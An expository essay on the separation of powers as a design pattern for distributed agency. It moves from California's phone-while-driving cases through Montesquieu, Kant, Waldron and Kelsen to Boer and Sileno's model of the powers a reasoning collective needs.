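# Separation of powers as a design for distributed agency, and the risk of one actor both directing and interpreting

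## The three branches, norms and institutional facts

The separation of powers is a principle of constitutional design under which different bodies make the laws, carry them out, and settle disputes about what they require. In most modern democracies these bodies are, respectively, a legislature, an executive (ministers, agencies, police) and the courts, although in parliamentary systems the first two overlap a good deal. The principle belongs to political theory, but *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (Boer and Sileno, 2018, revised 2026), a chapter on law and artificial intelligence, treats it as a clue to how any agent with many parts, such as a state, a company or a software system, keeps its reasoning in balance. Judging that idea requires some older distinctions, most of which can be introduced with the example of a traffic ticket.

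### A phone law in three pairs of hands

Legislatures make rules in advance and for everyone. In 2006 California's legislature banned driving "while using a wireless telephone" unless the phone allowed hands-free talking and listening and the driver used it that way. Executives enforce the rules in particular cases. An officer saw Steven Spriggs checking a map on his phone for a way around a traffic jam and wrote him a $165 ticket. Spriggs argued that the statute only banned talking. The state's lawyers read it more broadly and called their reading common sense, according to *Checking a Map App Is Not “Using” a Cell Phone*. Courts settle such disagreements, and Spriggs lost in two before a third sided with him in 2014. The statute was enacted a year before the first iPhone came out, and the judges noted that hardly anyone then did much with a phone except talk on it, as the Los Angeles Times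 reported in *Court says it’s legal to look at map on phone while driving* (2014).

The legislature then rewrote the rule in 2016 to cover "holding and operating" a handheld phone, again with an exception for voice-operated, hands-free use. The legislative records quoted in Trellis' *Court Clarifies Hands-Free Law in California* describe smartphones as "pocket-sized computers". In 2023 a court convicted Nathaniel Porter, who had received a $158 ticket for holding his phone and looking at a map while driving. A blog commentary named after the case, *People v. Porter* (2025), says that courts had "stridently disagreed" on the point. Judges in the county's Superior Court overturned the conviction because the offence "required active use or manipulation of the device", as quoted in California Insider's *Californians Get a Pre-Holiday Reminder*. The state appealed, and on 3 June 2025 the California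 Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *People v. Porter* (2025), holding that a driver who holds a phone to view a map is operating it, even without tapping the screen.

In a constitutional democracy, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt explains, the courts have the final word on what a legal rule means, and they justify a decision as a syllogism in which the rule is the first premise, the facts are the second, and the legal effect is the conclusion. For example, drivers may not hold and operate a phone, Porter held and operated a phone, and therefore Porter committed an infraction. The deduction is trivial. The difficulty lies in establishing the second premise, because someone has to decide whether looking at a phone counts as operating it. According to Hildebrandt, both the rule and the facts must be interpreted in this way before the syllogism can start.

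Police interpret the law, as courts do. The officer who stopped Porter had to decide what "operating" meant before writing anything down. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) also interprets the term whenever it explains the law to the public. Its press release summarizing the law for drivers uses "holding or using" a phone where the statute has "holding and operating". Read literally, the CHP's version covers more conduct. The difference may be a slip, and it is no reason to suspect bad faith, but the wider wording makes enforcement easier.

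### Montesquieu, Madison and a missing reason

Montesquieu gave the classic warning against uniting these jobs in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He divided the work of government into three powers: enacting laws; conducting war, diplomacy and public security; and punishing crimes or deciding disputes between individuals. He introduced the third as a second kind of executive power before naming it the "judiciary". Where one person or body both makes and executes the laws, he wrote, "there can be no liberty", because the same monarch or senate may enact tyrannical laws and execute them tyrannically. If judging were joined to law-making, he added, "the judge would then be the legislator", and if it were joined to the executive power, the judge "might behave with all the violence of ...".

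Forty years later, in *Federalist, no. 47*, James Madison defended the draft United States Constitution against the charge that it blended the branches. He agreed that the accumulation of all three powers in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny", whether those hands belong to one person or many, elected or not. But he read Montesquieu as objecting only when the same hands hold the whole of two powers. Madison argued that partial mixing was acceptable and universal. The British king could veto any law, though he could not make one alone. Maryland's constitution declared the three powers "forever separate and distinct" but let the legislature appoint the executive and the executive appoint the judges.

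Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, searched these passages from Montesquieu and Madison for an argument and found very little. Montesquieu claimed that uniting the powers brings tyranny, but he "never explained why". Waldron grants that tyrannical execution of the laws is always something to fear, but asks why it should be more likely when the person executing a law also wrote it. Montesquieu's remark that the judge would become the legislator only restates the union it is supposed to condemn. Madison assured his readers that Montesquieu gives fuller reasons in other passages but did not say which. Waldron still believes in the principle, and he builds his own defence of it from the idea of government as an orderly sequence of steps.

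The complaint is fair, especially about combining executive and judge, which Montesquieu covers in one sentence about violence. He came closer to a reason earlier in the book, in a line Waldron puts in a footnote. If a king sat as judge and an accused man went free, "one would not know if a man had been acquitted or pardoned". An acquittal rests on the law and the evidence, while a pardon rests on what the king wants. When the same person issues both, an onlooker cannot tell which has happened, and over time the king may become unable to tell as well.

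### Three principles with one name

People use "separation of powers" to mean several things. In *The Doctrine of the Separation of Powers and Institutional Theory*, Vile (1998) found "an extraordinary confusion" in the vocabulary. Waldron addresses this by distinguishing three principles that usually appear together. Separation of functions gives law-making, judging and executing to different actors because they are different kinds of work. Division of power forbids putting too much power of any kind in one place. Checks and balances let one actor block or review what another does. In *Federalist, no. 51*, Madison described their aim as designing the parts of government so that they become "the means of keeping each other in their proper places".

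Dividing power, separating functions and creating checks are distinct, and a state can do one without another. If a state gives the regulation of drivers' phone use to two agencies, one for the north and one for the south, and each writes its own rule, tickets drivers under it and hears their appeals, the state has divided power without separating functions. A state with a supreme legislature that may never try a case or enforce a rule has separated functions but left power largely undivided. The American president's veto is a check that lets the executive take part in legislation, which a strict separation of functions would rule out. The strict version, which Vile calls the "pure doctrine", confines each branch to its own function and allows nobody to serve in two branches. Vile concludes that the doctrine on its own has never given any country a stable government, which is why working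 constitutions combine it with checks.

The objection to letting one actor both direct and interpret concerns the combination of functions, not how powerful the actor is. A landlord who rules on whether the tenant has forfeited the deposit has little power compared with a state, yet something still seems wrong with the arrangement. Division of power doesn't explain what is wrong, because it requires only that power be spread out. Checks and balances might supply a remedy, such as an appeal to someone else, but they don't explain why this combination needs one more than others do.

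Even separation of functions is not a single claim. Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, counts six:

1. The legislature may not execute the laws.
2. The legislature may not judge cases.
3. The executive may not make laws.
4. The executive may not judge cases.
5. The courts may not make laws.
6. The courts may not execute them.

Sunstein argues that each proposition needs its own defence and that none is a logical truth, because they all rest on empirical judgments about how institutions are likely to behave, which could be wrong for some time or place. Under the first, for example, a legislature creates a crime but a prosecutor decides whom to charge, so a citizen faces punishment only if both agree. This protects liberty so long as the main danger is too much coercion. But if the executive is lazy, or beholden to the industry it regulates, and leaves the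 clean-air laws unenforced, requiring a second body's agreement may do more harm than good. American practice also departs from the list in places, since the Senate tries impeachments and executive agencies decide many cases. The fourth proposition is closest to the combination of directing and interpreting, and a good argument for the first or the fifth does not automatically support it.

### Norms, facts and powers

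A norm is a general rule that guides or limits conduct, such as a statute or a company policy. Ludwig (2020), in *The Social Construction of Legal Norms*, points out that legal norms are entirely human inventions and apply only within the jurisdiction of some legal system, so California's rule on phone use while driving does not bind a driver in Nevada.

An institutional fact is a particular fact that holds because an institution has declared it. Porter's conviction for an infraction is an institutional fact, since it could not exist without courts. The philosopher John Searle contrasts such facts with brute facts, such as Porter having a phone in his hand, which are true whatever any court thinks. Searle links the two kinds with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". (The dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017) uses A and B instead of X and Y.) For example, a judge's pronouncement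 counts as a conviction in a California traffic case. Institutional facts can also stack, as when the conviction counts as grounds for a fine. Searle's own category is somewhat wider than declared facts. Ludwig's examples include banknotes and chess pieces, which work because the people involved accept them in that role. Two train passengers can play chess with bottle caps if they agree on which piece each cap represents. With courts and agencies, people mostly accept the office, and whoever holds it makes the declarations.

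The same formula shows how much depends on interpretation. Porter's case depended on whether looking at a map on a phone in one's hand counts as operating it under the statute. The conduct was an offence in 2023, then not an offence, then an offence again in 2025, though the disputed wording did not change in that time. Whoever decides what counts as Y can therefore move the boundary of a norm without changing its text.

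The authority to settle such questions can be classified using two families of legal relations, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in 1913 and Boer and Sileno set out side by side. The first covers what people must or may do. It includes duties, the claims that match them, and liberties, which are the absence of a duty. The second covers who can change those positions. A person with a legal power can alter someone's legal situation by performing a certain act, as an owner does by transferring property, and the person whose situation can be altered has a "liability" to that change. Someone without that power has a "disability", and the other party has an "immunity".

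Power and permission are easy to confuse because they often coincide, but an official can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Suppose a police supervisor orders a patrol to give only warnings this week, and an officer writes a ticket anyway. The officer may face discipline, but if the authority to issue tickets comes from statute and not from the supervisor, the ticket is still valid and the driver has to answer it. If the officer also wrote "guilty" on the ticket, the word would have no effect, whether or not a rule forbade writing it, because an officer has no power to convict. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) explains that eFLINT, a computer language for expressing norms, represents both notions because a missing permission does not necessarily imply a missing power.

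Physical ability is a third, separate element. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a simplified case, loosely adapted from a real dispute over a Star Wars Lego collection, in which a shopkeeper acts as a broker, selling goods on an owner's behalf. The broker's power to sell lapses on insolvency, but the broker can still hand a box to a customer and take the money. Conversely, if a creditor seizes the stock after the owner has told the broker to sell, the broker has a duty to sell but no stock. Marino and colleagues want designers to look for such gaps in advance rather than leave them for judges to resolve.

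Interpretation with final effect is a legal power in Hohfeld's sense. Anyone is at liberty to hold a view about the word "operating" and able to announce it, but only the court's view changed Porter's legal position.

### One agent outside, many actors inside

People say that California fined Porter over a phone, although legislators wrote the rule, an officer applied it and judges decided what it meant. This is an example of distributed agency, in which several actors with different functions produce an action that observers attribute to one agent. Boer and Sileno describe it as a difference between an external and an internal view. A company seen from outside is a single actor that buys, sells and pursues goals, while from inside it is an arrangement of roles and departments. The external view has legal consequences, since the law places obligations on the provider of an AI system as one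 legal entity, however many components the system has. Ludwig connects the two views through authorisation, under which the act of a proxy counts as the act of the group.

A design pattern, a term from architecture and software engineering, is a reusable arrangement of parts that solves a recurring problem. It specifies what each part does but not who or what does it. Treating the separation of powers as a pattern for distributed agency means claiming that the division of work matters more than the particular institutions, such as parliaments and courts, that carry it out, and that the same division should recur wherever many actors have to behave as one. This claim is broader than a doctrine about states alone, so evidence from companies or software can also count against it.

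The phone cases give some reason for caution about drawing a general lesson. In both, the state wanted the fine and read the statute in a way that would allow it. The courts rejected that reading in Spriggs's case and accepted it in Porter's, so the state's stake in the outcome did not by itself make its reading wrong. Having separate judges did not produce agreement either. Officers also have to interpret the statute to write a ticket, though their interpretation is not final. The cases therefore leave open why the actor who decides what to do should not also decide what the rules allow.

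## Government as a sequence of separate steps

One argument for having different people make, execute and judge the laws treats these jobs as stages of a single process, each working on the result of the one before. Kant gives a compact version in *The Philosophy of Law*, the 1887 English edition of his *Doctrine of Right* (1797). He calls the legislative, executive and judicial powers a "political triad" and compares them to the three propositions of a practical syllogism, a deduction that ends in a decision about what someone must do or may have.

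### Law, command and sentence

The major premise is the law, which the legislator lays down for everyone. The minor premise is the ruler's command to act under that law. The conclusion is the judge's sentence, which settles what is right in the case at hand.

Suppose a state has unowned land, and its legislature passes a law that whoever encloses and registers a plot becomes its owner. A farmer plants a hedge around a meadow and files the papers. The land office, an executive agency, orders everyone to treat the meadow as enclosed and registered under the law. A neighbour who has always grazed goats there objects, and a judge concludes that the meadow belongs to the farmer. Kant describes the judge's function as "assigning every one what is his own", so a dispute about ownership is close to what he had in mind.

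Kant's minor premise is odd because it is a command. In the syllogism that Hildebrandt describes, the minor premise is a statement of fact, such as that Porter held and operated a phone. Kant explains that the executive's orders are decrees and not laws, because they decide particular cases, and that the executive prescribes rules to the people with "each case being brought under its application". On this reading, the land office's order both tells the neighbour to keep out and classifies a hedged meadow as an enclosed one.

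One person can work through all three propositions of a syllogism, so Kant's comparison shows at most that the three jobs differ. He argues separately for giving them to different people. He assigns law-making to the whole people because someone who decides for another person may wrong them, whereas people who all decide the same thing for everyone, themselves included, cannot wrong anyone. This argument works only as long as laws are general. Kant considers a government that both makes and executes the law despotic, because the governor should be subject to the law and removable by the legislature. He thinks neither the legislature nor the governor should judge, because an individual in court is passive before both and either might wrong him. Instead, fellow citizens should give the verdict through representatives such as a jury.

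Kant adds that judging would be beneath the sovereign's dignity, since a sovereign who judged could make a mistake and face an appeal to someone higher. This reasoning protects the sovereign more than the litigant. Kant also rejects checks on the supreme authority, arguing that a constitution cannot entitle any body to resist that authority, even when it breaks the constitutional laws, because the resisting body would then be supreme. His theory is therefore a fairly pure case of separated functions without checks and balances.

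### Three defects without a state

*Three Defects in the State of Nature* (Ripstein, 2009) gives a deeper argument for distinguishing the functions, based on a reading of Kant. If the farmer and the neighbour had no state, planting the hedge would be a one-sided act, and no private person can put everyone else under a new obligation just by deciding to. Only a law made in everyone's name can authorise the farmer to impose one. Even if the two agreed about who owned what, neither would have to keep off the other's land without some assurance that the other would do the same, and public enforcement provides that assurance. They might also disagree in good faith about whether a hedge encloses a meadow. Neither would have to defer to the other's judgment, so they would need a court whose ruling binds both.

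Hobbes and Locke blamed the trouble on human limitations, such as partiality towards oneself and limited knowledge. Kant's three defects would remain, in his words as quoted by Ripstein, "no matter how good and right-loving human beings might be". Unlike Sunstein's argument, Kant's argument as Ripstein presents it does not depend on predicting how institutions will behave.

Ripstein's argument shows that a state has to legislate, enforce and judge, but it seems a monarch could do all three. The clearest difficulty arises when the monarch has a stake in the case, because Ripstein says that the application of rights to particular cases cannot rest on the one-sided judgment of a party to the dispute. A monarch who wants the meadow for a road is a party, and by the same reasoning should not rule on the hedge. But nothing in the argument prevents the monarch from judging a quarrel between two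 farmers.

### Articulated governance

Waldron finds no adequate reason for separating powers in Montesquieu or Madison, so he supplies his own, which he calls articulated governance. He contrasts it with power that someone exercises all at once. He cites Jeremy Bentham's imagined case of a judge who passes a baker's shop, finds the bread underweight and has the baker hanged. Other bakers can work out that there is now a rule against short weight, but the first baker had no chance to follow it.

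Waldron takes his main example from the jurist A. V. Dicey. Servants lured Voltaire away from a duke's table and beat him while their master watched, and when Voltaire complained, he was imprisoned in the Bastille. Most people who hear the story are angry because the beating was an outrage, but Waldron asks what they would want if Voltaire had deserved it. They would still want a statute, enacted well beforehand, that prohibited what he had done and made corporal punishment the penalty. They would want a hearing where he could face his accusers and give his side. Finally, they would want an official to decide how and when to carry out the sentence, leaving time for an appeal.

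The fuller version of this process has ten parts by Waldron's count. He doesn't number them and says that the number does not matter, but one way of dividing them is:

1. Someone sees that the state may want to take a certain kind of action.
2. Lawmakers debate it as general policy and draft norms to authorise it.
3. The people's representatives settle the wording and vote.
4. The state announces the norms to the public and to the agencies that will administer them.
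5. People and firms arrange their affairs around the norms.
6. The agencies fit the norms into their existing work and plan inspection and enforcement.
7. A dispute or an alleged violation arises.
8. An agency brings a case.
9. A court hears argument about the facts and about what the norms mean.
10. The court decides, and officials enforce its order if they have to.

Waldron writes that the purpose of separating the steps is to "channel" government action, "not restrict it". The state can still reach the same outcomes, but only through a process that lets the people affected learn of the rule, plan around it and contest the charge. An elected leader must follow this process even for a policy that voters plainly chose. Waldron grants that a more involved process makes action harder, but he probably understates how much, since some prosecutions will fail in court and some policies that officials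 could have carried out quietly will not survive a public debate.

Waldron's test requires more than the consent of all three branches. If a legislature, a court and a minister each voted to have Voltaire beaten, the process would still fail the test, even though each of them had a veto. The legislature should decide what the rule is for anyone, without considering Voltaire at all. Madison and others had worried about American state legislatures that, soon after the revolution, passed resolutions to put particular people out of business or confiscate their estates.

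Waldron thinks that one person could, up to a point, go through the steps in order. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, judges in the Diplock courts often tried criminal cases without a jury. A judge would laboriously issue directions to himself, as he would have to a jury, then make findings of fact, and only then consider the sentence. Thomas Hobbes, who opposed any separation of powers, likewise imagined a sovereign who holds every power but still publishes laws in advance and sets up courts to apply them. Waldron prefers such a ruler to one who merely lashes out, but he doubts that the discipline would last. Hobbes himself did not always keep to it, arguing in one place that if one person judged and another executed, "nothing would be done".

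Waldron concludes that the tradition was wise to insist on separate offices and separate people. His evidence is thin, because we can learn little about how rulers behave from lapses in Hobbes's prose. His conclusion also depends on the assumption that a single person would sooner or later merge the steps. Without that assumption, the value of orderly steps is a reason to have the steps, but not to give them to different people.

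### The lawmaker's knowledge

Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *The Social Contract* (1762) gives a good argument for uniting the powers, in a passage that Waldron quotes. Whoever makes a law "knows better than any one else how it should be executed and interpreted", so it seems that no constitution could be better than one that unites the legislative and executive powers. If the legislature could simply explain what it meant, a judge would not need to work out whether a hedge encloses a meadow.

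Rousseau rejected the conclusion because he thought it was not good for the people as a body, who make the laws, to turn their attention from general matters to particular cases. Legislators who ruled on individual farmers' hedges and ditches, for example, would soon draft enclosure laws with those farmers in mind. His concern is with how laws are made, so it gives little reason to separate judging from executing, since judges and officials both deal with particular cases.

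His opening premise is also weaker than it looks. The California legislators of 2006 had no special knowledge about map apps to pass on. When lawmakers never considered a case, asking them what they meant amounts to asking them for a new rule and applying it to someone who has already acted.

### Where the executive comes in the order

Kant puts the executive's command after the law and before the judgment, while Waldron's short version puts the court second and enforcement last. They differ partly because the executive acts both before and after the court. In Waldron's ten-part version, agencies plan enforcement and bring the case, the court holds a hearing, and officials then carry out its order. Kant also notes that a judge depends on the executive to give people what is theirs. In a lecture that Ripstein quotes, Kant uses the same order as Waldron, saying that justice determines what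 is right through a public law, applies it to each case, and then enforces obedience.

The order of the steps can still matter a great deal to the person affected. A hearing might have spared Voltaire his beating if it had come first, but afterwards it could only have compensated him.

It also affects who interprets the rule. If the land office's view that a hedge counts as an enclosure is already a premise when the case reaches court, the judge has only to draw the inference. If nobody may remove the goats until a court has found that the statute covers the meadow, the office's view is just one side's argument. Kant can hardly have wanted courts to be so idle, given that he leaves the question of guilt to juries. Taken literally, however, his syllogism gives the decisive classification to the executive, and Waldron's sequence gives it to the court. A defender of separate steps who worries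 about officials interpreting their own powers has reason to prefer Waldron's order. (Both versions run in a straight line, whereas Boer and Sileno describe a loop.)

### Differences of degree

A more basic objection is that the stages are not different kinds of work. The Austrian jurist Adolf Merkl developed this objection as part of his theory that the legal system is a hierarchy of norms, which the legal theorist Hans Kelsen then adopted. According to *Hans Kelsen's Allgemeine Theorie der Normen and Power-Conferring Norms* (Tusseau, 2021), Kelsen credited Merkl in 1923 with showing that the opposition between creating law and applying it is only relative. Kelsen also admitted that his own first major book had shared the prejudice that law is found only in general statutes.

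Kelsen lays out the legal hierarchy in *Kelsen on the nature and development of constitutional adjudication*, a translation of a 1929 essay. Its typical levels, from top to bottom, are the constitution, statutes, decrees (general rules that an administrative agency issues), individual decisions by courts or officials, and enforcement. An act at any level between the top and the bottom applies the norm above it and creates law for the level below.

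In the meadow example, the legislature applies the constitution when it enacts the enclosure statute by the prescribed procedure. The land office applies the statute, but it also makes law if it decrees that a hedge at least a metre high counts as an enclosure. The judge applies the decree and creates a norm for one person by ordering the neighbour to keep the goats out of the meadow. A bailiff then drives the goats out. Each actor has less discretion than the one before, from the legislature, which is bound only by the constitution and has wide discretion, to the bailiff, who has almost none.

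Even Ripstein, in his reading of Kant, says that no general principle determines what counts as taking control of land, so a legal system has to choose among competing definitions. The metre-high hedge is one such choice, and nobody could have deduced it from the statute.

If Kelsen is right, every judge is to some extent also a legislator, which is the combination Montesquieu warned against. Waldron admits that judges make law and calls it a difficulty for his view, perhaps an unavoidable one. When a judge makes law in deciding a case, the parties' rights depend on a new rule imposed retroactively.

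*Debating Weber and Kelsen in the 21st Century* (Turner and Mazur, 2025) adopts Kelsen's word "metamorphosis" for the way the will of the voters changes form as legislators turn it into statutes, judges interpret the statutes, agencies write rules, and officials apply them. Each change leaves discretion to people with aims of their own, who find new ways around the controls on them. An official may therefore do something that no voter wanted, even when every step was carried out properly.

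The usual reply is that a difference of degree can still justify different institutions. Many countries let shops sell weak painkillers off the shelf but require a prescription for stronger doses of the same drug. A body with wide freedom has little higher law to measure its choices against, so it makes sense for voters to elect it and for its debates to be public. Where the freedom is narrow, it makes more sense for a trained person to hear both sides and give reasons that others can compare with the rule. Kelsen comes close to this when he explains why a legislature cannot be organised as a court. His main reason, more than the difference in function, is that other considerations determine how a legislature is made up, above all the choice between democracy and autocracy.

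This reply doesn't explain why there should be exactly three branches, because a continuous slope has no natural steps and Kelsen's list of levels doesn't single out three. Agency decrees are especially hard to place because they are general, like statutes, but the executive issues them. For these, Waldron asks that the people who write an agency's rules be, as far as possible, different from the people who administer the rules and decide cases under them, even if they all work for the same branch. This keeps the three tasks but gives up the idea that each belongs to its own branch.

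Kelsen argues for dividing powers so that different bodies can control one another, not because they do different kinds of work. For this reason, he prefers the word "division" to "separation" when describing a democratic republic. Mutual control prevents a dangerous concentration of power and, more particularly, keeps each body's actions within the law. He calls it "politically naïve" to expect a parliament to annul its own statute because another body has found it unconstitutional. Parliaments regard themselves as free creators of law, although by his account they are also applying the constitution.

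Kelsen used constitutional monarchy as an example. Jurists treated the monarch's signature on a statute as confirmation that the legislative process had been constitutional. Kelsen complained that this left constitutional review to the power that most needed to be controlled. He wanted an independent constitutional court instead, though he conceded that such a court would itself be legislating, since annulling a statute is as general an act as enacting one.

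The point about degrees doesn't undermine this argument, which depends on how an act relates to the norm above it, whatever kind of act it is. The argument rests on an observation about how legislators see themselves, and Kelsen's only evidence for it is the politics of his time. But if he is right about legislators, there is little reason to expect a land office to be more reliable when it reviews its own rule about hedges.

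## A model of agency that yields the three branches

Unlike Kant and Waldron, who begin with the steps of government, Boer and Sileno begin with a single reasoning agent and list what it needs to act sensibly. They then look for the same items in collectives such as states, and find the work of legislatures, executives and courts among them.

Boer and Sileno rely on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating something as an agent because attributing wants and beliefs to it is an easy way to predict its behaviour. Anyone can predict that a child who likes sweets will walk over to a bowl of them, but predicting this from the child's physiology would be hopelessly complicated. A city has no mind, but its behaviour can be predicted in the same way if we treat it as wanting fewer fires and believing that bad wiring causes them. It doesn't matter to Boer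 and Sileno whether such states literally exist. A designer can still ask which offices form the city's wants and which form its beliefs.

### From a reflex to a conflict

The simplest agent has only reflex rules, which link a stimulus to a response. For example, a tenant leaves the flat when the smoke alarm sounds. To do this, the tenant must react to the alarm and be able to walk out. In the model, a susceptibility (S) is a disposition to react to something, and an affordance (A) is an action the agent can take in its present situation. So far the tenant needs no beliefs or goals.

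Reflexes go wrong when one stimulus can have several causes. The alarm also sounds when a neighbour burns toast. A tenant with a model of the world can treat the alarm as evidence and settle on an explanation before acting. Boer and Sileno call the agent's beliefs expectations (E). These include beliefs about the present ("the neighbour is making toast") and conditional predictions ("if this were a fire, the hall would be getting hot").

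To decide what to do, the tenant needs a commitment (C) as well as knowledge of what is going on. A commitment is what an agent wants or has decided to bring about. In the full model, action begins when a commitment conflicts with an expectation. The tenant wants the air to be clear, believes that the flat is full of smoke, and looks for an affordance that would resolve the conflict, such as opening a window. If the tenant learns that the smoke is coming in from the street, the sensible action is to shut the window, although the commitment has not changed.

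AI researchers usually describe agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Boer and Sileno object that this template doesn't explicitly include what an agent can do or what it can notice, so they add affordances and susceptibilities. They also treat desires and intentions as earlier and later stages of commitment. For instance, the head of a housing office may want both to empty dangerous flats and to keep families housed, and has to rank the two before acting on either.

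The four elements date from 2015, when Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *Commitments, Expectations, Affordances and Susceptibilities*, borrowed four rules from psychology to connect commitments with actions:

- **Acquire.** The agent lacks something it wants and can get it, as when a tenant without heating buys a stove.
- **Keep.** The agent has what it wants and can avoid losing it, as when the tenant has the stove serviced.
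- **Prevent.** Something unwanted has not happened yet and the agent can head it off, as when the tenant sweeps the chimney to avoid a fire.
- **Cure.** Something unwanted has already happened and the agent can undo it, as when the tenant puts the fire out.

Acquiring and curing respond to a mismatch that already exists, while keeping and preventing respond to one the agent only foresees, so expectations have to include predictions. Sileno and colleagues thought the agent-programming platforms of the time dealt mostly with acquiring. That would be a serious limitation in a model of a city, since much of what cities do is prevention, including fire safety and flood defence.

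The wording of a goal can affect which rule applies. *Aligning Law and Action* (Sileno, 2016) compares a duty to finish a thesis within four years with a ban on letting four years pass without finishing it. Standard logics of obligation treat these as equivalent. Sileno argues that they affect the person bound by them differently, because the duty calls for acquiring and the ban for preventing, and each makes the person attend to different things.

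Each of the four elements can also be positive, negative or absent. The 2015 paper illustrates this with Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without losing his ship to them. He put wax in his sailors' ears, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to ignore any orders he gave before they arrived. The sailors had no susceptibility to the Sirens, whom they could not hear. They had a negative susceptibility to Ulysses's commands, because a command now made them avoid doing what he asked.

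The difference between a negative expectation and an absent one matters for institutions too. A housing office that has never inspected a flat has no expectation about whether it is dangerous. An office that has inspected the flat and passed it has a negative expectation, that the flat is not dangerous. If the ceiling then falls on a tenant, the two offices have made different mistakes.

### Adding norms and institutional facts

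A tenant's wants and beliefs may change within a day, but a collective needs some of its wants and beliefs to last and to be the same for everyone who acts on its behalf. Boer and Sileno therefore add norms (N) and institutional facts (F) to the model. They treat a norm as a "structural commitment" that corresponds to a want, and an institutional fact corresponds to a belief in much the same way.

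Suppose a city council wants nobody to die in a house fire. It adopts a bylaw that lets the housing office close any dwelling that a tribunal has found "unsafe". The bylaw is a norm. If the tribunal declares the top flat at 14 Mill Street unsafe, that is an institutional fact, and it holds until someone with the authority reverses it, even if every member of the tribunal comes to doubt it privately.

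Boer and Sileno draw on the economist Ronald Heiner to explain why an agent would bind itself with general rules instead of choosing the best action each time. When a problem is much harder than an agent is competent to solve, the agent tends to do better over time by following simple rules than by trying to find the optimum. Skilled chess players, for example, rely on routine openings and save their inventiveness for later in the game. A housing office with thousands of flats and a handful of inspectors has good reason to follow simple rules too.

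Most people encounter norms as expectations. A landlord who does not care about the council's aims still has a reason to repair the stairs if they expect the city to close unsafe flats. In the 2026 revision, Boer and Sileno explain that norms and institutional facts affect an individual's reasoning by changing the rewards the environment offers. The same bylaw can therefore be the city's commitment and the landlord's expectation. Sileno and colleagues call a legal position "extrinsic" because the person who holds it can ignore it but cannot change it the way they can change their own plans.

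This also explains why norms and institutional facts need different degrees of publicity. A norm has to reach the people who are supposed to follow it. Many institutional facts, such as a tenant's eligibility for benefits, should go only to people who need them for their work. Boer and Sileno don't treat this as a strict division, since companies often keep their policies from outsiders.

### The ten powers

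With six elements in place, Boer and Sileno distinguish ten powers that act on them.

| Power | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Sets a commitment (C) | The head of the housing office decides to get the top flat at 14 Mill Street closed |
| Operational | Acts by means of an affordance (A) | A crew locks the flat |
| Enabling (opposite: disabling) | Makes an affordance (A) available | The caretaker gives the crew the key |
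| Regulatory | Turns a commitment (C) into a norm (N) | The council turns its aim of preventing fire deaths into a bylaw |
| Publishing | Puts a norm (N) into a form the public can consult | The council posts the bylaw on its website |
| Interpretative | Interprets observations to produce expectations (E) | An engineer concludes that a fire would cut off the only way out |
| Monitoring | Senses something by means of a susceptibility (S) | An inspector visits and sees a single wooden staircase |
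| Attention (opposite: diverting) | Activates a susceptibility (S) | A newspaper report gets inspectors to start checking staircases |
| Declarative | Turns a belief (E) into an institutional fact (F) | The tribunal declares the flat unsafe |
| Registering | Records an institutional fact (F) | A clerk enters the finding in the housing register |

"Power" has a broad sense here. According to the 2026 revision, not every item is a legal power of the kind Hohfeld described. The tribunal's declaration changes the landlord's legal position, but when the caretaker hands over a key, this may change only what the crew can physically do.

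Half of the listed powers belong to the side of the collective that changes the world, and half to the side that finds out about it. On the first side, directive, regulatory and publishing powers turn a want into a decision, then a rule, then a document. On the second, interpretative, declarative and registering powers turn an observation into a belief, then an official fact, then a record. The other four powers concern acting and perceiving. The 2015 paper had already treated affordances and susceptibilities as counterparts on these two sides.

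Official acts depend on publishing and registering. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, a legal concept has to exist outside people's heads to have institutional status. For example, nothing changes for the landlord if the tribunal's members privately agree that the flat is unsafe but never issue a finding.

### Matching powers to branches

In the 2018 version, Boer and Sileno match one power to each branch. The executive concentrates directive power, the legislature regulatory power and the judiciary interpretative power. The 2026 version gives each branch a second function, so that the executive directs and executes, the legislature makes norms and publishes them, and the judiciary interprets and declares. ("Executive" is not among the names of the ten powers, but Boer and Sileno presumably mean operational power.)

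The additions fill a gap in the 2018 account, whose mapping gave nobody declarative power. The judiciary needs that power to turn its beliefs into institutional facts, which is how they affect everyone else. Without it, a court could only offer interpretations, as an expert witness does. The 2026 version also claims slightly less about the origin of the branches, saying the model offers "a basis" for them rather than "the basis".

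Even the longer mapping assigns enabling, monitoring, attention and registering powers to no branch, though Boer and Sileno discuss some of them as candidates for separation in their own right. The grouping into three branches therefore depends partly on knowing in advance that there are three. Someone unfamiliar with Montesquieu could equally well sort the same ten powers into two groups, one for acting and one for finding out, or into six, one for each element.

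### Once round the loop

The 2018 version also explains why different actors should perform the functions, by describing how the functions limit one another. The 2026 revision keeps the claim that separating powers maintains the balances of a reasoning agent, but drops this description from the passage. The description has four steps, which the flat in Mill Street can illustrate.

Norms constrain expectations. Because of the bylaw, the housing office has to form a belief about whether the flat is unsafe. Any views its inspectors have about the rent or the colour of the kitchen are irrelevant. The bylaw also changes what other people expect. The landlord now expects to lose the rent if the staircase stays as it is.

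Expectations then produce institutional facts, which give the norm a new context. The inspector tells the tribunal about the single wooden staircase. The landlord replies that the alarms work and that nobody has ever been hurt there. The tribunal comes to believe that a fire would trap anyone living on the top floor, and it declares the flat unsafe. The text of the bylaw has not changed, but the city has now applied it to a building with working alarms and one wooden staircase, a case its drafters may never have considered.

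Institutional facts enable or inhibit affordances. The office can order the tenants out, and they have to comply, only once the tribunal has made its finding. Until then, the head of the office has no lawful way to close the flat, however much they want to, even though the crew's tools would work. Marino and colleagues name the two possible mismatches between legal power and physical ability. An ability is "illegitimate" if no power covers it, like the crew's ability to lock the flat before the tribunal has ruled. A power or duty is "ungrounded" if its holder can no longer carry it out, like a duty to lock a flat that has since burned down.

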